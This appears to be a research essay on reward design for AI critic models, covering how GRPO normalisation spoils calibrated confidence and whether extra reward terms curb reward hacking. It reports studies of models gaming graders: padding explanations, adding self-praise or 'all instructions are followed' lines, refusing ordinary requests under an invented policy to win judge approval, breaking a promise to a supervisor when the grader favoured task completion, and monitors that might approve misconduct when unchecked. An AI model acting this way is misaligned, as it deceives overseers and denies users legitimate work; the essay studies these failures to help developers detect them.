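The penalty's name is misleading, because it checks only the critique's verdict. A critique counts as a hallucination if it objects to a solution with the right answer or approves one with the wrong answer. A critique that invents a fault in a solution with the wrong answer is therefore not penalized.

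The penalty still keeps false alarms from earning high rewards. Suppose a critique objects to a right solution, but six of eight corrections return to the right answer anyway. A reward for corrections alone would give this false alarm 0.75, while SCOP gives it −0.25. A critique that flags a wrong solution and leads to three right corrections out of eight earns 0.375.

Removing the critique's reward lowered average accuracy from 68.8% to 64.2% for a DeepSeek model and from 78.4% to 73.2% for a Qwen model. When Bao and colleagues widened the gap between the rewards for right and wrong verdicts from 1 point to 2, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. Raising the correction bonus from 0.2 to 1.0 made almost no difference to the DeepSeek model's accuracy and raised the Qwen model's by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. Some of these changes may be noise, because adding 1 point to the rewards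 for both right and wrong verdicts, which leaves the gap the same, also changed accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

### How normalisation can spoil an honest confidence

GRPO can undo a proper scoring rule's incentive for honesty before the score is used to update the model. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, using the logarithmic score as the reward. One task used artificial data with known probabilities. In the other, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell.

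| Algorithm | Artificial data: ECE | Artificial data: accuracy | Gene experiments: ECE | Gene experiments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial data, ordinary GRPO drove every prediction to the lowest or highest value allowed. Accuracy did not reflect the problem, because predictions of 70% and 99% fall on the same side of 50%.

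The Brier score shows why this happens. Suppose a critic reports the probability that a solution is faulty, the true probability is 70%, and all its reports are close to 70%. For each unit that a report rises, a slight increase gains 0.6 units of reward if the solution is faulty and loses 1.4 if it is sound. Since the solution is faulty 70% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out on average.

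But all the critiques in a group assess the same solution, so they share one outcome. Their rewards differ less when the solution is faulty than when it is sound, so GRPO divides by a smaller spread when it is faulty. After the division, reporting higher confidence gains 1 unit if the solution is faulty and loses 1 unit if it is sound. The average is now 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the confidence upwards. The Brier score has in effect become the linear score described earlier, for which the best report is always 0% or 100%.

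The error also compounds. When reports are near 50%, the two spreads are equal and the target is the true 70%. Once reports reach 70%, the effective target rises to 84%, and once they reach 84%, it rises to 93%. Bereket and Leskovec describe the same feedback loop for the logarithmic score. They also find a similar bias in the advantages that the Brier score produces, though they trained models only with the logarithmic score.

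Later work supports the finding and qualifies it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model to search for news and forecast events, and extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, GRPO replaces the true probability q of outcome k with a target proportional to

q(k) / σ(k)

where σ(k) is the spread of the group's rewards when outcome k occurs. If three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the spread is twice as large for the second as for the others, the targets become 59%, 18% and 24%. The distortion can therefore flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes, as well as cause overconfidence. In experiments with both the Brier and logarithmic scores, Ye and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse and left accuracy largely unchanged.

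*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) found a related problem in training that tells a model how confident it must be before answering. A higher target brings a larger penalty for errors, but in a group with only two reward values the division removes this difference in penalty, as it cancels a developer's payoffs for hits and false alarms. Subtracting the mean without dividing preserves the difference.

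The case for dropping the division is weaker for other terms. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that dividing helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. The tool-calling model that never learned its format also suggests that removing the division everywhere is risky.

GDPO is therefore likely to work against honest confidence. When the reward terms are simply summed, differences between right and wrong verdicts often account for most of the group's spread, so GRPO divides by roughly the same number whether the work is faulty or sound. That should protect the calibration term, except when all the critiques reach the same verdict and differ only in confidence. GDPO always divides the calibration term by its own spread, so the distortion should appear in every group. This follows from the formulas, but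 none of these experiments trained a critic with a composite reward, so we don't know how much it would matter in practice.

A reasonable compromise would be to normalise detection, explanation and correction separately, and only subtract the group's mean from the calibration term. If the calibration term then needs rescaling, the developer can divide it by its spread across the whole batch. This divisor is the same for faulty and sound work, so it preserves the balance that rewards honesty.

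## Whether more terms make a reward harder to game

Developers often add a term to a critic's reward to stop one kind of cheating, as Shao and colleagues did when their verifier could invent faults without losing reward. Four scores can be harder to game than one, depending on how the developer combines them, what assigns them and what the critic learns to aim at.

### The argument for more terms

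Call a critique an exploit if it earns a high reward without doing the critic's job. The argument then has three steps:

1. Each term gives a low score to some exploits.
2. An exploit must score well on every term to earn a high reward.
3. Each added term therefore leaves fewer exploits that work.

A bad critique exploits the composite reward only if it passes every term, so adding a term can remove exploits but can't add any. If each of three terms passes 10% of bad critiques, and their errors are independent, 0.1% of bad critiques pass all three.

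A critic may still learn to game a reward that has few exploits, because reinforcement learning reinforces the ones it finds. Suppose a critic writes 16 critiques of each of 10,000 pieces of work, half of the critiques are bad, and one in 1,000 bad critiques passes all three terms. About 80 bad critiques would pass. If one of them is the only critique in its group to earn a reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, so training strongly favours similar critiques. A low pass rate might therefore only delay the hacking, unless exploits are so rare that the critic never samples one or honest critiques earn the same reward more easily.

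### Terms that block an exploit

The best evidence for the first step comes from Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to state the decision of an access-control policy and cite the features that explain it. These policies allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered to each decision. The model's true score is mainly the F1 of precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the model cited).

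The team then degraded this exact checker in seven ways and trained a model against each version for 150 steps. The true scores below come from 96 held-out cases, and the starting score was 0.731. Where two scores are given, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used in training | True score after training | Features cited, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
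| Recall only, no precision | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| One policy rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Similar features merged | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 |
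| Language model reads the citations | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The first two rows differ mainly in the precision term. Without it, the model padded its explanations with irrelevant features, and its recall reward reached 0.974 on the held-out cases while its true score fell below the starting level. So the precision term blocks this exploit. F1 is also low whenever precision or recall is low, so high recall can't fully make up for poor precision.

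This task resembles a critic's because the model gives a verdict with reasons, and padding is similar to naming invented faults. But the model explained fixed rules rather than looking for errors in another model's work. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the team repeated the experiment with different software and models, the checker in the third row lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally.

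*AdvancedIF* (2025) reports a similar success in training models to follow instructions. In early experiments, the model added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the grader. The developers added two criteria that require the grader to check for such tricks, and report that this fully solved the problem. The reward is 1 only if a response meets every criterion, so a response that fails either new criterion earns no reward.

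In image generation, adding a second reward made reward hacking milder and delayed it, but did not eliminate it. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (where the "critic" is a value model), first trained a model on GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains the requested objects in the right arrangement. The model drew the objects but often left out the background. When they added HPS, a score trained on human preferences, the scenes became richer. With long enough training, however, the model could still come to rely on shortcuts, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early. They support these findings with example images but do not report how often the hacking occurred.

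A delay could also mean only that the model was learning more slowly. Liang and colleagues found this with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Runs with and without the penalty had similar hacks once they reached similar rewards. Comparing runs with and without HPS at similar rewards would show whether HPS blocks the shortcut or only slows training.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer and another to rate attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then trained a chat model on the combined score, using prompts unlike the reward models' training data. A larger reward model, which they treated as the true measure, scored the chat model steadily higher as training went on. But when they used the combined score to pick the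 best of up to 405 answers, it did worse than the preference score alone. They blame the attribute model, which was weaker because detailed ratings are scarce.

Training one network to produce both kinds of score worked better. The preference score from this joint model did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. Training on attributes had improved the grader, so the reward could stay a single number. If this carries over to critics, a developer might gain as much from training the explanation judge on detailed ratings as from adding terms to the critic's reward.

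### When one score makes up for another

The second step of the argument fails for a weighted sum because an exploit can score badly on one term and make up for it on the others. The short, tidy, wrong answers in the work of Yuan and colleagues received such high rewards in this way.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that included a term they knew to be worthless. One judge scored the quality of an answer, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a useless feature, such as particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a set format. An answer could lose almost half a point of quality and still earn a higher total reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with one useless feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned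 the useless feature while its quality score fell or stopped rising. On HealthBench, training on quality alone raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, it ended at 36.1.

This also supports a further objection, that each new term gives the model something new to exploit. How soon the model exploited a feature seemed to depend on how common the feature was in good answers compared with bad ones. Particular words and blessings were about equally common in both early in training, and the model was exploiting them by steps 68 to 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers and took until step 460 or later. A critic's reward may carry the same risk. If good critiques tend to quote more passages, a bonus for quoting would probably be easy to exploit early in training. Reducing the bonus may not help much, since once the habit had started, it spread at about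 the same speed with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0.

A bonus for self-praise is a worst case for extra terms. A term for finding true faults or proposing working fixes rewards something useful most of the time. Developers can also multiply the scores or use a gate, which restores the second step for any exploit that some term scores at zero. But the critic then learns nothing from problems where none of its critiques passes every term.

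Developers can also check a term before adding it. Arunkumar and colleagues built pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often each checker scored the worse one higher. The decision-only checker did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the checker in the third row of the table did so 21% of the time. They also recorded whether each checker tended to overrate or underrate explanations. In the original runs, checkers that overrated did about 2.3 times as much harm at the same rate of ranking errors. The estimate is imprecise, but the difference is plausible because a lenient checker rewards an exploit the model can learn, whereas a harsh one mostly wastes good examples. On this evidence, a judge that sometimes rejects true faults should be safer than one that sometimes accepts invented ones.

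### Terms that share a grader

The 0.1% figure assumes that errors in the three terms are independent. If one judge scores all three and the same trick fools it each time, 10% of bad critiques still pass, the same as with a single term.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a reward with far more terms than any critic's. The rubrics have about 26 criteria per question, and one model grades them all in a single call. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. At regular checkpoints, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these judgements that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

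A better grader therefore helped much more than a long list of criteria. But the two graders made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. Both accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for points an answer only implied, and accepted statements that were only roughly on topic. So a second language model may be a less independent check than its accuracy suggests.

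Even a good grader could not make up for gaps in the criteria. After training with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include and only 9% to things it should avoid. A critic's reward can have the same imbalance, because the terms for hits, named faults and working fixes all reward the critic for adding something. A developer should check that the penalties for false alarms and invented faults are large enough.

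In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, used its scores to train smaller judges, and then trained chat models against the smaller ones. Judges that scored responses without first reasoning led to severe reward hacking at every size up to 14 billion parameters, although it appeared later with larger judges. The chat models earned nearly the maximum score from the judge used in training while their gold-standard scores fell. Giving the largest judge a rubric for each question raised its agreement with the gold-standard judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the hacking continued.

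When small judges had learned to reason like the gold-standard judge, the chat models' gold-standard scores kept rising, but the team read the outputs and found that one 8-billion-parameter model was gaming the judges. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The gold-standard judge still accepted these responses after the team rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark, also accepted them, and the small model scored 89.6% for creative writing there, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

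A critic's developer doesn't have to use the same judge for every term in the reward. A test suite can score correction and known labels can score detection, so only explanation needs a language model as judge. A critic that fools this judge with persuasive writing can't raise its correction score the same way, because the writing won't make a broken program pass its tests.

However, terms with different graders can still depend on the same label, so one bad label can make all of them wrong. For example, an answer key labels a solution sound even if bad reasoning happened to reach the right answer. A critic that correctly objects to the reasoning then loses the detection reward, and it loses calibration reward too if it was confident. It also gets no reward for improving the answer, because the answer was already right.

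### When the actor learns from the critic

So far in this section, only the access-control study trained a model on something close to a critic's task. The others trained chat models, image generators and question-answering models, so their results are relevant to critics only because the mathematics of the rewards is the same. *RLAC* (2025) trained critics, but with a single-term reward. It also let the actor learn from them, which creates a problem not covered by the argument for more terms.

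In RLAC, one model, the actor, writes a biography or a program. A second model, the critic, names one thing likely to be wrong with it, such as a doubtful fact or a test the program might fail. An outside validator checks the critic's claim against Wikipedia or a reference solution. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the actor earns 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models train on these rewards.

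The researchers compared this with one version that kept the critic frozen and another that replaced the validator's checks with random labels. The table shows the average number of facts per biography for a 4-billion-parameter actor.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained with the actor | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
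| Random labels instead of the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

The actor trained with the frozen critic learned to output less, which left the critic less to flag. This setup had the highest share of correct facts, but the actor trained with a critic that kept learning produced more correct facts than it had before training.

In the code experiments, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. This was probably because the frozen critic missed errors that it could have found, rather than because the actor had fewer errors left. The critic that kept training still exposed errors at a rate above 39%, even though its actor was better, solving 93.3% of problems on one benchmark compared with 92.1% for the frozen critic's actor. The terms in a critic's original reward can't prevent this once its training has stopped.

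Training the two models together also carries a risk. Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey of reward hacking that evaluators and the models they judge often develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. RLAC may have avoided this because the critic and actor had opposing objectives and the validator decided which was right. With random labels, the actor ended up slightly worse than it started.

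With a refinement reward, the critic and the actor both gain when the revision is correct. If both are learning, the easiest way to earn the reward might be for the critic to write out the answer and the actor to copy it. Adding a verdict term based on the same answer key wouldn't discourage this, because a critic that can solve the problem will usually get the verdict right too.

### Critics that aim to please the grader

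The exploits above are specific habits, such as padding or self-praise. A model could also learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Then, on a coding task, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though it could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

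| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants the task done | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The grader's influence also grew on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, while the relative influence of users, leadership and the law changed much less. The evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model family, and o3 was not trained as a critic.

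If a trained critic tended to report what it expects the grader to accept, rather than what is wrong, extra terms would give it more detail about what the grader accepts. It would write the same critiques as a critic that reports what is wrong wherever the grader is accurate. The two would differ where the grader has a known weakness, or in deployment, where there may be no grader. For example, a monitor with this tendency might flag theft reliably in training and then approve it when it expects no one to check. The argument for extra terms is that a more accurate grader leaves fewer cases where the two critics differ, which is valuable even if the critic's aim is wrong.

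Nobody has shown that critics behave this way. Critics usually receive far less reinforcement learning than o3 did, but many start from reasoning models that have already had a lot of it, so they could inherit the habit. Developers could use the same method to test a critic, training one copy on documents in which the grader likes long lists of faults and the developers want only serious ones, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. If the length of the lists follows the grader's stated preference, the critic is optimizing for the grader. A negative result would be less informative, because Højmark and colleagues found that models don't always recall such documents while working on a task.

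### Testing for gaming

Developers should plot each term separately during training, since a rising total can hide a falling term. It also helps to split scores that are themselves averages, such as F1, into their parts. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested models on real access policies, one that cited nearly everything had the highest F1, 0.779, because its recall was 0.965. Only its low precision revealed the problem. Separate plots would still miss an exploit that fools a term itself. For example, if a critic learned a phrase that its explanation judge always accepts, its explanation score would appear to improve steadily.

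A grader that played no part in training can catch some of these cases. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, but the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Developers should also ask the new grader a different question, such as which critique is more useful overall, because a strong grader that uses the original criteria will miss what they leave out. This test would not catch the invented-policy trick, which fooled judges that had no part in training. Liu and colleagues found that trick by reading the outputs themselves, so developers should also read a sample of critiques.

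Removing one term at a time and retraining shows what each term prevents. If critiques fill up with invented faults once the explanation term is removed, that term had been preventing them. The recall-only run in the access-control study is close to such a test. Testing a reward with four terms this way takes five training runs, one with the full reward and one without each term, or ten if each is run twice to allow for chance. The method would miss an exploit that two terms both reward. A critic that earns both localisation and explanation rewards for always blaming the last step may keep doing so when either term is removed.

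Developers can also set aside work with planted faults and sound versions of the same work, and never train on either. The planted faults measure hits and the sound controls measure false alarms, so a critic can't improve on both just by flagging more or less. Developers need many controls, because a monitor that raises no false alarms on 100 of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, enough for false alarms to outnumber real cases when misbehaviour is rare. This test would miss a critic that has learned to recognise planted faults and checks other work less carefully. Højmark and colleagues show a few transcripts in which models identified a choice as a test and picked the answer they thought the testers wanted.

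Explanation length and the number of faults named are both easy to track, but they can move in different directions. In one padding run of the access-control study, explanations shrank from 65 words to 57, much as they did with the exact checker. But the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the padding run, while it fell from 5.3 to 3.9 with the exact checker. Counting faults should therefore reveal padding that a word count misses. Neither count would reveal that a critic had replaced a true fault with an invented one.

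A language model can search the training logs for new habits. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late outputs, without access to the separate quality and bonus scores, and estimates when hacking began. Across six hacked runs, the agent's best version was off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that judged each step separately missed three of the six hacks. Because every run contained a hack, these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent could also miss a habit that the critic had before training, because early and late critiques would look the same.
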